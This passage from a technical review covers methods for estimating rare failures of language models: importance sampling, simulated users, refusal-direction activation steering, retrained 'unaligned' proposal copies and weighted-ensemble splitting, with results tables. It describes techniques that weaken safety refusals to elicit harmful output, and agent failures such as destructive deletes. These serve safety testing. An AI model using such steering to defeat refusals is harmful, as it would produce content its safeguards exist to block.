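Eshra and colleagues compared RARETRAP with direct sampling in four cases, running RARETRAP five times in each. Its average estimate fell within the 95% confidence interval from direct sampling in all four. They claim accuracy only over the range of probabilities that these comparisons cover. Another experiment gives a rough idea of the scatter in the estimates. When they raised the over-generation threshold from 20,000 tokens to between 32,768 and 100,000, the estimate rose in two of four cases, by factors of 1.6 and 1.9. With the same prompt distribution and greedy decoding,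 a response can't be more likely to exceed a higher threshold than a lower one, so either the two estimates have a combined error of at least that factor or the random matrices differed between the runs.

Ties in the score, such as when several prompts produce responses of the same length, also cause errors that the method doesn't correct. In one configuration, with 100 numbers in $z$ instead of 200, the threshold did not rise between two levels, and the study gives no estimate after 5,500 queries.

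Eshra and colleagues warn that their probabilities are controlled reference measures and don't estimate how often these behaviours occur in deployment. Few real requests resemble strings of 40 tokens chosen from noise. The failures are still useful for debugging. For example, some models wrote that they were stuck or should ask for clarification, and then kept generating text.

### Simulated users

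A language model can also play the user. A tester can sample as many conversations as needed from this simulator without calculating their probabilities. If the tester alters only the agent's model, the simulator's probabilities cancel in the importance weights, like those of any other part of the environment. The resulting failure rate is correct for conversations with the simulator, but its relevance to real ones depends on how closely the simulator matches real users.

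*Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) examines simulators that follow an instruction about what kind of user to play. A common way to build one is to have a model label logged real conversations, reading each in full, and then train the simulator to reproduce the user's messages given the label. But the label depends on how the agent in the logs behaved. If that agent gave unhelpful answers, many users will be labelled "frustrated", and a simulator told to play a frustrated user will then be angry even with an agent that answers perfectly.

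Tennenholtz and colleagues illustrate the bias with an agent that recommends one of two products. Customers buy the good product 80% of the time and the poor one 20% of the time. The logged agent recommended each equally often, so half of the conversations ended in a purchase. A new agent that always recommends the good product should sell to 80% of customers. But the simulator draws the label "purchase" at the logged rate of 50% and then simulates a conversation with that outcome, so it estimates the new agent's success rate at 50%.

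Correcting the simulated conversations would require another importance weight, the probability of the user's messages under the true conditional distribution for the new agent divided by their probability under the simulator. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that if this ratio has a variance of at least $v$ at every turn, the variance of the whole weight after $T$ turns is at least

$$(1+v)^T - 1.$$

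With $v = 0.1$, this lower bound is 1.6 after 10 turns and 116 after 50. The bound grows because the new agent differs from the logged one, so it grows even if the simulator has learned the logged conversations perfectly.

The researchers tested this with conversations in which people shopped for shoes with one of 13 AI assistants. They trained simulators on nine assistants and tested them on the other four. The table shows the variance in the total number of words the user wrote, relative to real users.

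| What the simulator receives | 2 turns | 4 turns | 6 or more turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed label | 1.76 | 3.52 | 7.19 |
| A fixed label and the assistant's instructions | 1.28 | 1.35 | 2.14 |
| A user state updated every turn | 1.14 | 1.29 | 1.44 |
| An updated state and the assistant's instructions | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.07 |

With a fixed label, this ratio grew by an average of about 42% per turn. The simulator with a fixed label also wrote too much on average, using 25.4 words per turn with a terse assistant, compared with 11.7 for real users. The best simulators updated the user's mood and intentions before each message, using only the conversation so far, so that information about how the conversation would end couldn't leak into its beginning.

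Word count is only a proxy for the weight in the theorem, and most of these conversations were short. They still bear on failure rates, partly because some simulators receive the assistant's instructions. If such a simulator receives a description of the altered model when it talks to that model, its replies have different probabilities under the two models, and those probabilities no longer cancel in the weight. The tester can prevent this by giving the simulator the target model's description in both cases.

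All of these comparisons also concern common behaviour. On WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, real users made highly detailed requests 11.5% of the time, while the simulator that updated its state every turn did so 21.1% of the time. A simulator that is wrong by a factor of nearly two about common behaviour could be much further off about the unusual messages that lead an agent into a one-in-a-million failure. The estimated failure rate includes any such error in full, because the simulator's probabilities cancel out of the weight.

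## Altered language models as proposals

A proposal for text can change either a language model's inputs or the model itself. Changing the inputs is simpler when the tester has specified the input distribution, because the importance weight is then a ratio of two known probabilities.

### Skewing the inputs

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) skews the inputs to small transformers, the type of neural network used in current language models. It estimates the probability that a particular token, $t$, is the model's most probable next token.

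The search for a proposal can use the model's logits, the scores a transformer computes for every possible next token. The token with the highest logit is the most probable, so an input that raises the logit of $t$ is closer to failure, even if another token still has a higher one. Wu and Hilton have two proposals that use this. ITGIS uses gradients to find input tokens that would raise the logit of $t$, and makes those tokens more likely at each position separately. MHIS moves through whole inputs with a Metropolis–Hastings chain that favours a high logit for $t$, so it can find combinations of tokens that raise the logit only when they appear together.

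Both kinds of importance sampling did better than extrapolating from the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally), and extrapolation did better than direct sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which covers probabilities from one in 100,000 to one in a billion, points out that one of the extrapolation methods can be biased because it treats uncorrelated parts of an activation as independent.

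*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) skews the questions put to larger models. It replaces the names and numbers in nine school maths problems with blanks, which gives about 100,000 versions of each. The reference distribution fills every blank uniformly at random. The model answers each question $K$ times, and the question counts as a failure if the majority answer is wrong.

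The failures clustered. On one problem, 86% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct's failures occurred when a particular number was 1. On another, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong.

The proposal gives each blank its own distribution over values. Kim and colleagues fit these distributions with ten rounds of the cross-entropy method. In each round, they compute the weighted share of failures in which a blank had a given value, and move that value's probability a tenth of the way towards this share. They then use a defensive mixture in which 10% to 50% of the questions are ordinary ones.

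The largest saving was a factor of 156, for Gemini on one problem with 16 answers per question. On the same problem, the saving was a factor of about 3 with eight answers and almost nothing with four, because votes among fewer answers leave more random errors, which don't cluster. No other combination of model and problem reached a factor of 18, and many were below 2. These figures account for the search, but Kim and colleagues picked the best combination of search size and final sample size after seeing the results. A tester who has to choose them in advance could save less.

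Despite the title, most of the estimates are for failure rates between about 0.01% and 0.1%, or three to four nines of reliability. Where a million questions produced no failure, Kim and colleagues give only an upper bound on the failure rate, about five in a million. The method does have the advantage of needing only the model's answers.

### Steering a model towards failure

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, keep the request fixed and alter the model. They began with direct sampling, sending each of 313 harmful requests 10,000 times to each of five openly available, safety-trained models. None of the requests used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable token, a judge model rated its responses as harmful for 1.6% of requests. When it sampled 10,000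 responses per request, at least one was rated harmful for 74% of requests. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27%.

To estimate the rate for each request with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues build a proposal by activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs. The difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests gives a direction associated with refusing. Weakening the activations along that direction makes the model refuse less often. A stronger change produces more harmful responses but also moves the proposal further from the target model, so they adjust it in two ways.

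The first is to mix the steered model's probabilities $q$ with the target's probabilities $p$ at every token:

$$q_{\text{mix}} = (1-\alpha)\,q + \alpha\,p.$$

Mixing at each token resembles Hesterberg's defensive mixture but gives much weaker protection. Hesterberg's mixture limits the weight of a whole run, while mixing at each token limits only that token's ratio, to $1/\alpha$. The limit for a response of $T$ tokens is therefore $(1/\alpha)^T$, which is about $10^{30}$ for $\alpha = 0.5$ and 100 tokens. Per-token mixing still satisfies the coverage condition.

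The second adjustment is to switch back to the target model after the first few tokens. All later ratios are then 1, so the weight is a product of only a few factors. This works best when the beginning of a response largely determines whether the rest is harmful.

Angell and colleagues use a version of the cross-entropy method to choose the steering strength, the mixing share and the switching point together. They apply it to responses generated with random settings for a tenth of the requests, then use the chosen settings for all 313.

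The paper reports that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, so that 500 samples are enough to estimate a rate of around one in 10,000. The direct estimates used for comparison came from only 10,000 samples per request. At a rate of one in 10,000, that many samples contain one failure on average and none 37% of the time. The comparison excludes requests with no failures in the direct sample, so the remaining direct estimates at this rate are about 58% too high on average. The agreement between the two methods is good evidence that the new method is accurate for rates of one in 1,000 and above, weaker evidence at one in 10,000 and no evidence for much rarer failures.

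However, the study also reports much smaller probabilities. Grok-3 paraphrased 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, and the paraphrases often changed the estimate by several orders of magnitude. For Phi-4, the estimate was five in a trillion for one request and 1.5 in 1,000 for one of its paraphrases. Angell and colleagues used direct sampling to check the paraphrases with the highest estimates, and it did produce harmful responses. A probability of five in a trillion is too small to check that way. Phi-4 might almost never comply with that request, or the steered model might have missed the way Phi-4 usually complies.

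They also estimated rates of flattery and of invented facts in two models, using 20 leading but harmless questions for each. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer behaviour.

### Sampling a tilted set of completions

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, by Dorman and colleagues, leaves the model unchanged and exponentially tilts the distribution of its completions, using a score $s(x)$ of the finished text $x$. The heat-wave algorithm produced its tilt by copying simulations as they ran, whereas Dorman and colleagues use a Markov chain over finished texts, a method that chemists call transition path sampling:

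1. Start with an ordinary completion.
2. Cut it at a random point and let the model write a new ending.
3. Accept the new version if $\theta s$ has gone up or stayed the same. Otherwise accept it with probability $e^{\theta (s_{\text{new}} - s_{\text{old}})}$, and keep the old version if it is rejected.
4. Repeat from step 2.

With $\theta = 1$, for example, the chain accepts about 14% of new endings that lower the score by two. The model's probabilities cancel in the acceptance rule because the model generated both the old and new endings, so the tester needs only completions and their scores.

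Each tilt strength covers a different part of the distribution. To combine the samples, Dorman and colleagues give each completion the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{1}{\sum_j \alpha_j\, e^{\theta_j s(x)} / M(\theta_j)},$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the share of the samples drawn with tilt $\theta_j$. The normalising constants $M(\theta_j)$ are unknown, but each one is itself an average that the same weighted samples can estimate. This gives as many equations as unknowns, and a procedure called MBAR, from computational chemistry, solves them together.

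They tested the method on TinyStories-8M, a small model trained on children's stories. The model continued a fixed opening about a rhinoceros for 100 tokens. They scored each completion in two ways, by an index of how hard the text is to read and by the logarithm of the completion's probability. For each score, they spent about 400 million tokens on the chains and as many on direct sampling. The chains reached reading levels that never appeared in 4.2 million direct completions, and estimated densities several orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling did. Many of the hardest texts consisted largely of one syllable repeated dozens of times, to which the model assigned quite high probability.

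These estimates cannot be checked against an independent reference in the tails. When Dorman and colleagues compared results from half of each chain with results from the whole chain, some tail estimates changed by nearly their full value. The researchers therefore consider these estimates likely to be right to within an order of magnitude.

### Training a copy of the model to fail

Yang and colleagues use a retrained copy of the target model as the proposal, in a method they call Iterative Unalignment. Changing a model's parameters affects which token it chooses after any preceding text, so a single change can coordinate its choices over many steps. They train only a small set of added parameters (LoRA), which worked about as well as retraining the whole model and took less compute.

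They split the squared relative error of the estimate into two parts:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)}{p^2} = \frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2}{r}\right].$$

Here $r$ is the share of the proposal's runs that fail. $\chi^2$ measures how much the relative frequencies of the various failures differ between the proposal and the target model, and is zero when they match. The toy agent's 90% slip rate made the first part almost zero and the second very large.

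Training therefore has to make failures common without distorting their mix. At first, nearly every run passes, so the yes-or-no test gives the training no direction. Yang and colleagues use a surrogate, a stand-in for the event that changes smoothly with the proposal's parameters. If the event is that a token $v$ appears, the surrogate is the average log-probability that the proposal gives to $v$ at each step:

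$$S = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ln q(v \mid y_{<\ell}),$$

where $y_{<\ell}$ is the text before step $\ell$ and $L$ is the number of steps. This number is informative even if the model never writes $v$. A penalty $R$ adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the proposal's and the target's next-token distributions at every step:

$$R = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{u} q(u \mid y_{<\ell}) \ln\frac{q(u \mid y_{<\ell})}{p(u \mid y_{<\ell})}.$$

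The training loop is as follows, with the settings used for single-token events:

1. Start with an exact copy of the target model and a penalty strength $\beta = 10$.
2. Draw 128 runs from the copy, compute their importance weights and test each one for the event.
3. Change the copy's parameters slightly in the direction that increases the average of $S - \beta R$ over these runs.
4. Calculate the effective sample size as a fraction of the number of runs. While fewer than 10% of the runs fail, use all 128 and aim for 0.5%. After that, use only the failing runs and aim for 10%.
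5. Raise $\beta$ if the effective sample size is below its target and lower it if it is above, but never below 0.1.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until there have been 300 rounds. Then freeze the copy, draw fresh runs and estimate $p$ from their exact importance weights.

Adjusting $\beta$ matters because any fixed value can make the penalty too weak or too strong. If the penalty is too weak, the copy keeps producing a few easy failures and the estimate is far too low, and if it is too strong, the copy rarely fails.

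The divergence $R$ can be estimated from a batch of 128 runs because it depends mostly on runs that the copy produces often. A penalty on $\chi^2$ would seem more direct, but its value depends mostly on failures that the copy rarely produces, and these are usually missing from a batch. When Yang and colleagues trained with a chi-square penalty, the weights of the failures were spread over many more orders of magnitude than with $R$. Applying $R$ only to failing runs also did worse, because the early batches contained no failures and so had no penalty.

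### Events with known probabilities

The researchers tested the method on 319 events in three families, using GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). The outputs were 10 to 50 tokens long.

For the largest family, the event is that a particular token $v$ appears anywhere in the output. Its probability can be estimated precisely from ordinary runs. At each step until $v$ appears, the tester adds the probability that the model gives to $v$, and the average total over many runs estimates the probability of the event. Every run contributes a positive amount, even though almost none contains $v$. About a million runs gave a probability of four in a billion with a relative error of 0.74%, although the expected number of runs containing $v$ was only 0.004. These events therefore don't need importance sampling, but testers can use them to check a method intended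 for failures that can't be estimated this way.

The second family requires three given words, in either a fixed order or any order. In the third, a simple classifier sums a score for each token in the output, and the event occurs when the estimated probability of profanity passes a threshold.

Yang and colleagues asked how many runs each method needs for 95% of its estimates to be within a factor of ten of the true probability $p$. Direct sampling needs about $3/p$ runs, the same number as in the rule of three.

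For single tokens with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in 100 million in 50-token GPT-2 outputs, direct sampling needed 92 million runs on average, while Iterative Unalignment needed about 1,100. At the reported speeds, those 92 million runs would take a graphics processor 25 days, while training one proposal takes 18 minutes. Even including training, Iterative Unalignment reduced the compute needed for such events by more than 800-fold on average. This held at every output length and every accuracy plotted, from within a factor of ten to within a factor of about three. Across 80 tests of both models, with probabilities down to one in a billion, the median reduction was 5,670-fold for estimates accurate to within a factor of ten.

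The saving is much smaller for the word combinations, and for common events there is none. The table shows GPT-2 outputs of ten tokens.

| Event | Probability | Saving in runs | Saving in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three words in order, most common | 2.6 in 1,000 | 12× | 0.017× |
| Three words in order, rarest | 1.3 in a million | 2,090× | 35× |
| Three words in any order, most common | 6.6 in 1,000 | 1.8× | 0.007× |
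| Three words in any order, rarest | 3.7 in a million | 196× | 11× |

A figure below 1 means the method takes more computation than direct sampling, up to 146 times as much for the most common event in the table. The any-order events are harder because the proposal has to cover six orders instead of one.

GPT-2's output met the strictest profanity threshold with a probability of about nine in 100,000. Iterative Unalignment needed 64 runs instead of 35,000, but by the published timings, training a proposal takes 213 seconds, while the 35,000 direct runs take 160. The result for Gemma-2 is similar. Training a proposal for each event is worthwhile only when failures are rarer than this or the tester needs a more precise estimate. Angell and colleagues saved samples at higher failure rates partly because one steered model served all their requests.

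Gemma-2 also needed about four times as many runs as GPT-2 for single tokens in the same range of probabilities. Yang and colleagues suggest that its larger vocabulary, 256,000 tokens against about 50,000, may be partly responsible. This increase is a reason for caution about extending the results to commercial models, which are far larger than either.

### Rival methods on the same events

Yang and colleagues also used the single-token events to test the Markov chain method of Dorman and colleagues against known answers. They used the same surrogate as the score and gave the chains 1.38 times the compute of Iterative Unalignment with 128 final runs. The table gives one estimate from each method for each of five tokens, with GPT-2 outputs of ten tokens.

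| True probability | Iterative Unalignment | Markov chain |
|---|---|---|
| 6.2 in 10,000 | 6.2 in 10,000 | 6.0 in 10,000 |
| 11 in a million | 7.5 in a million | 7.4 in a million |
| 1.8 in a million | 2.4 in a million | 0 |
| 12 in 100 million | 9.4 in 100 million | 0 |
| 1.4 in 100 million | 1.3 in 100 million | 0 |

The chains found no failures for the three rarest tokens. The procedure included the standard convergence check, but that check compares chains with one another, so it can't detect a region that none of them has visited. The missed failures may be due as much to the tilt as to the chains. Yang and colleagues used the same tilt strengths for every event, and these raised the share of runs containing the most common token only from 6.2 to 10.4 in 10,000. With a stronger tilt, the chains might have found the rarer tokens.

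The cross-entropy method, which trains the proposal to imitate its highest-scoring runs, also did poorly. After 300 rounds of the classical version, a token with a probability of 11 in a million appeared once in 64,000 runs, about as often as in the unaltered model. Without the importance weights, the proposal concentrated on the runs it had already seen and gave severe underestimates. A version that searched for a good steering vector saved compute on outputs of 10 tokens but not on outputs of 50.

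Imitation can reinforce only tokens the proposal has sampled, whereas the surrogate's gradient also uses the probabilities of unsampled tokens. A further test suggests that a more flexible proposal also helps. When the researchers kept the same training objective but allowed only a steering vector or a fixed adjustment to the logits, the errors were larger and the savings shrank faster as the required accuracy increased.

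Yang and colleagues also tried twisted sequential Monte Carlo, a relative of splitting that copies promising unfinished outputs. They scored each output by looking two tokens ahead. Across ten events with probabilities between one in a million and one in a billion, the method was slightly less efficient than direct sampling, because the copies soon shared only a few beginnings.

All of these comparisons come from the paper that introduced Iterative Unalignment, and they used events for which it had an excellent surrogate. The paper didn't test the steering method of Angell and colleagues, because that method needs examples of the failure.

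### Where the first failures come from

Building a proposal usually requires examples of failures, which are usually hard to produce without a proposal. Kim and colleagues' search learns only from wrong answers, so a round with no wrong answers leaves the proposal unchanged. If the failure rate were one in 10 million, their largest search, ten rounds of 100,000 questions, would have about a 90% chance of finding no failures. They omitted combinations of model and problem that produced too few failures.

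Angell and colleagues partly avoid the problem by creating failures artificially. They compute the refusal direction from harmful and harmless requests, so they don't need any harmful responses. For flattery and invented facts, they instructed the model to show the trait and kept the responses in which a judge model found it. They still need failures to choose the settings, but they get these from the steered models. Using instructed failures assumes that they resemble the ones the model produces unprompted. If nobody has seen a type of failure, researchers may not know what to instruct the model to do.

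The methods of Wu and Hilton, Dorman and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues can start without a single observed failure, but they need a score that rises before the failure happens. When the failure is the appearance of a particular token, that token's logit is an ideal score. Yang and colleagues discuss a harder case, in which an agent obtains elevated permissions and then issues a destructive delete command. They suggest using the delete command alone as the surrogate, since every such failure includes one. Many of the proposal's runs would then contain a delete command without the permissions, which would waste those runs but not bias the estimate.

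A surrogate that covers only some of the failures does more damage. Suppose an agent destroys data with a delete command in one run out of 10 million and by overwriting files in nine out of 10 million. A proposal trained to issue delete commands would probably give an estimate of about one in 10 million, a tenth of the true rate, and the effective sample size could still be high. The penalty $R$ can't prevent this error, because it only keeps the proposal close to the target model, which almost never overwrites files.

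Yang and colleagues tested a small version of this problem. They took a proposal trained to produce one token and used it for events that also accepted other tokens, and for events that required further tokens. In both cases, the error grew as the event moved further from the surrogate. A tester may not know all the ways a real failure can happen, and so can't tell how far the surrogate is from covering them.

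## Splitting applied to language-model outputs

Splitting does not change the model, but it depends on a good score. Researchers first tried it on networks for which a score was easy to find.

In 2018, Webb and colleagues estimated how often small random changes to an image would change a classifier's answer. A classifier computes a logit $z_i$ for each class $i$. If $c$ is its answer for the original image, the score of an altered image $x$ is

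$$s(x) = \max_{i \neq c} z_i(x) - z_c(x),$$

which rises as another class catches up with $c$ and reaches zero when the answer changes. They also tested a small collision-detection network with 500 safety properties. Formal verification, which proves mathematically whether a violation exists, had shown that 172 of the properties could fail. Splitting found violations of all 172 in about three seconds each. Direct sampling took about three minutes and 10 billion samples per property and missed the eight rarest. On an image classifier with about two million parameters, the two methods agreed wherever direct sampling was feasible.

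Language models lack such a convenient score. Changing one token can change the meaning of a whole prompt, so a Markov chain can't easily make small changes to text. A half-written response also has no margin that shows how close it is to becoming harmful. Eshra and colleagues avoided changing the text directly by applying subset simulation to the random numbers that generate their prompts. Other researchers have copied half-written responses, activations or scored examples.

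### Half-written responses

In October 2026, Liu and colleagues applied the weighted ensemble to text. Each walker is an unfinished response to the same prompt, and the original model extends it by a set number of tokens between checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the algorithm sorts the walkers into bins meant to hold responses with similar prospects of failure, and gives each occupied bin $b$ about the same number of places, $n_b$. It then splits and merges walkers in a single step by filling each place with a copy of a walker from that bin, drawn at random in proportion to weight. Each copy gets the weight $W_b/n_b$, where $W_b$ is the total weight of the bin's walkers.

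Suppose that 990 of 1,000 equally weighted walkers are in an ordinary bin and 10 are in a promising one, and that each bin gets 500 places. The ten promising responses then have about 50 copies each, and each copy has a weight of 0.00002. About 60% of the ordinary responses disappear, and the rest carry more weight.

The proof that the estimate is unbiased uses the eventual-failure probability $h$, which nobody has to calculate. Liu and colleagues follow the sum

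$$S = \sum_i w_i\,h(x_i)$$

over all walkers. At the start, every walker has $h = p$ and the weights sum to one, so $S = p$. Extending a response changes its $h$, but the average change is zero, because $h$ already averages over everything the model might write next. Copying also leaves the expected sum unchanged. The $n_b$ copies in a bin each have weight $W_b/n_b$, and each comes from walker $i$ with probability $w_i/W_b$, so their expected contribution is

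$$n_b \cdot \frac{W_b}{n_b} \sum_{i \in b} \frac{w_i}{W_b}\,h(x_i) = \sum_{i \in b} w_i\,h(x_i).$$

When the responses are complete, $h$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, so $S$ is the estimate, the total weight of the failures. The proof holds for any binning rule that uses only what the algorithm has seen so far, even one that changes between checkpoints.

The choice of bins does affect the variance, which Liu and colleagues divide into two parts:

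$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \sum_{\text{checkpoints}} \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i w_i^2\,U_i\right] + \sum_{\text{checkpoints}} \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_b \frac{W_b^2}{n_b}\,V_b\right].$$

$U_i$ is the variance in $h$ that the next stretch of text will add to walker $i$, and $V_b$ is the variance in $h$ among the walkers in bin $b$. Good binning groups walkers with the same $h$, which makes $V_b$ zero. It also assigns more walkers, with smaller weights, where $U_i$ is largest.

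### Scoring text before the harm appears

A judge run on unfinished text measures only the harm already present, and the first few words of a story are almost always harmless. If the bins are based on its scores, two openings can be put in the same bin even if one is much more likely to turn toxic.

Liu and colleagues therefore use k-means, a standard clustering method, to group early walkers with similar hidden representations, the lists of numbers the model computes at each layer as it reads the text. The method only requires walkers with similar representations to have similar values of $h$. Nobody has to interpret the groups or predict $h$ from the representations. At a later checkpoint, when there is enough text to judge, the algorithm switches to bins based on the harm score.

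Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, train a score instead. Their twist function $\psi_t$ takes the first $t$ tokens of a response and estimates the expected reward of the finished response. If the reward is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the ideal twist function is $h$.

Twisted sequential Monte Carlo uses this score both to copy walkers and to choose tokens. Each walker draws its next token $y_t$ from a proposal $q$, and the algorithm gives it the weight

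$$\frac{p(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{q(y_t \mid y_{<t})} \cdot \frac{\psi_t(y_{\leq t})}{\psi_{t-1}(y_{<t})}.$$

The ratio of $p$ to $q$ corrects for sampling tokens from $q$ instead of $p$, and the ratio of twists favours walkers whose estimated chance of failure has risen. The algorithm copies walkers in proportion to their weights. The product of the average weights over all steps estimates the failure probability $p$, with $\psi_0$ set to 1 and the failure test replacing the last twist. With the ideal twist function and a proposal proportional to $p\,\psi_t$, all walkers have equal weights at every step and the estimate has no error.

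The twist function must be learned from examples. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues introduced contrastive twist learning, which raises $\psi$ on the beginnings of texts with a high reward and lowers it on beginnings to which the current $\psi$ gives too much weight. They also give lower and upper bounds on the logarithm of the estimated quantity. The lower bound holds because the logarithm of an unbiased estimate is too low on average. The upper bound requires an exact sample from the target distribution, which for a rare failure means a real failing response.

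Four of the five people who wrote the weighted-ensemble paper published an adaptive multilevel version of twisted sequential Monte Carlo in August 2026. They class it with the methods that learn a proposal and did not include it in the comparison below.

### The story test

Liu and colleagues compared these methods on TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on children's stories. The model continued a story about a girl who finds a huge old cabinet, and a toxicity classifier determined which continuations counted as failures. Each method could generate 14,336 responses. The competing methods were twisted sequential Monte Carlo and the steering method of Angell and colleagues.

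The table gives estimates per 100,000 responses. The reference rate is 1.24, from about a million direct samples. The direct-sampling row and the gains for the two competing methods are calculated from the published figures.

| Method | Average estimate | Spread between runs | Runs that gave zero | Final responses that failed | Gain over direct sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 1.24 | 2.94 | 84% | 0.001% | 1 |
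| Layer 4, then harm score | 1.29 | 2.00 | 2.9% | 76.7% | 2.16 |
| Layer 3 and last layer, then harm score | 1.25 | 2.07 | 5.9% | 53.8% | 2.02 |
| Layer 3, then harm score | 1.19 | 2.93 | 8.8% | 54.0% | 1.01 |
| Harm score only | 1.86 | 4.79 | 5.9% | 97.3% | 0.38 |
| Random bins | 2.14 | 7.00 | 91.2% | 0.1% | 0.18 |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 | 4.31 | 12.5% | 44.7% | 0.47 |
| Steering | 1.67 | 3.72 | 10.9% | 45.0% | 0.63 |

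The gain is the number of direct samples that would give the same variance, divided by the number the method used. A gain of 2.16 means direct sampling would need about 31,000 responses to match the variance of the best weighted ensemble. The published gains can be calculated from the spreads if the spreads are standard deviations. In that case, both rival methods did worse than direct sampling.

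Harm-score bins made 97% of the final responses toxic but gave a much noisier estimate than direct sampling, probably because the algorithm kept copying the few stories that sounded toxic early on. Stories that turn toxic late would stay in bins with few walkers and large weights, so one of them could raise the estimate sharply. The effective sample size did not reveal the problem, since it was 751 for the harm score and 752 for the best setting. It was highest for random bins, at 4,085, although almost none of their responses were toxic.

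Random bins gave an estimate of zero in 91% of runs, more often than direct sampling would. Splitting without a useful score repeatedly discards and duplicates walkers at random, which adds noise.

Even the advantage of the best setting is uncertain. The reference rate comes from only 13 failures, so it has a relative error of 28%. Liu and colleagues also rank the methods by how close their average estimate is to the reference, and report errors of 1.0% and 4.2% for the two best settings. With a spread of 2.00, the average of 40 runs would still typically be off by about 25%, so much of that apparent accuracy is luck. (The share of weighted-ensemble runs that gave zero is always a multiple of 1/34, which suggests 34 runs rather than the stated 40.) The three layer settings were also selected from a larger set, and the best of many noisy results tends to look better than it is.

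Twisted sequential Monte Carlo and steering each used 10,240 of their 14,336 responses for training, leaving 4,096 for the estimate. Direct sampling with 4,096 responses would have a spread of 5.50, so if the training responses were not counted, the gains would be about 1.6 for twisted sequential Monte Carlo and 2.2 for steering. A tester who trained once and then drew many more responses would get closer to those gains.

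### Why other studies report larger gains

Other studies report much larger savings. Angell and colleagues found that steering needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling. Yang and colleagues' retrained models needed about 1,100 runs, compared with 92 million for direct sampling.

The difference comes partly from how accuracy is measured. Yang and colleagues count the runs needed for 95% of estimates to be within a factor of ten of the truth. For the story test, direct sampling would need about $3/p$, or 242,000 responses, to meet that standard. The best weighted ensemble gave a non-zero estimate in 97% of its runs with 14,336 responses. If nearly all of these estimates were within a factor of ten, its gain by this measure would be at least 17. The gain measured by variance is smaller because variance also depends on how far off the worst estimates are.

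Studies also count preparation differently. Yang and colleagues' figure of 1,100 runs excludes training, and Angell and colleagues spread their tuning over 313 requests, whereas in the story test each competing method's training was counted against a single prompt.

The savings also depend on the type of failure. Yang and colleagues reported their largest savings for the appearance of a particular token and much smaller ones for combinations of three words. For toxic stories, there is no guide as informative as the model's own probability for a single token.

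Some methods that need fewer samples may give biased estimates. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, a LessWrong post, describes a method that mixes the model under test, Qwen 3 4B, with a second model and extrapolates from the mixtures. In a commenter's example, the second model's insults are always "numbskull", so adding more of it to the mixture makes that word more common but not "buffoon". If the original model mostly says "buffoon", the extrapolated rate of insults will be far too low. More samples would not correct this error, whereas a weighted ensemble remains unbiased however badly the tester chooses the bins.

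The quality of the score also limits the gain from splitting. Cérou and colleagues' formula gives a relative error of about 10% for this event if adaptive splitting uses the ideal score and a budget of 14,336 runs. The best weighted ensemble had a relative error of 161%, and direct sampling would have 237%. However, the formula assumes a process that moves continuously, whereas a story can turn from harmless to toxic in a single word, and even a perfect score couldn't divide that jump into smaller steps.

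### Harmful requests to larger models

Liu and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B on harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, with 1,024 responses per method and five runs. The last column shows the spread that direct sampling would have with the same budget, calculated from the reference rate.

| Type of request | Reference rate | Weighted ensemble | Spread | Spread of direct sampling |
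|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 2.23% | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 3.19% | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.31% | 0.07 | 0.16 |

For disinformation and harassment, the weighted ensemble did no better than direct sampling. For illegal goods, its spread was less than half as large, which corresponds to a gain of about five. This gain is very uncertain because there were only five runs. Splitting plausibly helps more with rarer failures, but none of these failures is rare enough to need it.

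Twisted sequential Monte Carlo and steering both had larger errors, though the comparison was hardly fair to them. On the disinformation requests, 1.6% of the responses from twisted sequential Monte Carlo and 2.3% of those from steering were harmful, compared with 2.6% from the unaltered model. Training therefore gave neither method a useful proposal, probably because 1,024 responses left too little data for it.

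### Changing the definition of failure

A finished weighted ensemble can be reused if the definition of failure changes. Its walkers represent the whole range of responses, so a tester can apply the new definition to the saved responses and add up the weights of those that fail.

Liu and colleagues tried this with a story about a rhinoceros. They set up each method for a strict toxicity threshold and then lowered the threshold, which raised the reference rate from 4.4 to 28.9 per 100,000. Without new samples, a weighted ensemble that used hidden representations and then the harm score estimated 28.5 per 100,000, and one that used only the harm score estimated 33.0. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo estimated 11.3, and steering estimated 12.1.

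The rival methods concentrated on stories that met the strict threshold and produced too few of the milder ones. An ideal proposal for the strict definition would never produce the milder stories, so its estimate would be biased under the wider definition. A proposal that can produce every response stays unbiased, but most of its estimates will probably be too low. This experiment only widened the definition. If the new definition had covered a different kind of harm, the weighted ensemble would not have made extra copies of those responses and might have contained very few of them.

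Using the hidden representations requires access to the model's internals. Liu and colleagues point out that a tester without this access can still use the harm score, but on the cabinet story the harm score did worse than direct sampling. They also suggest grouping the responses with a separate text-embedding model, but haven't tested this.

### Copying activations

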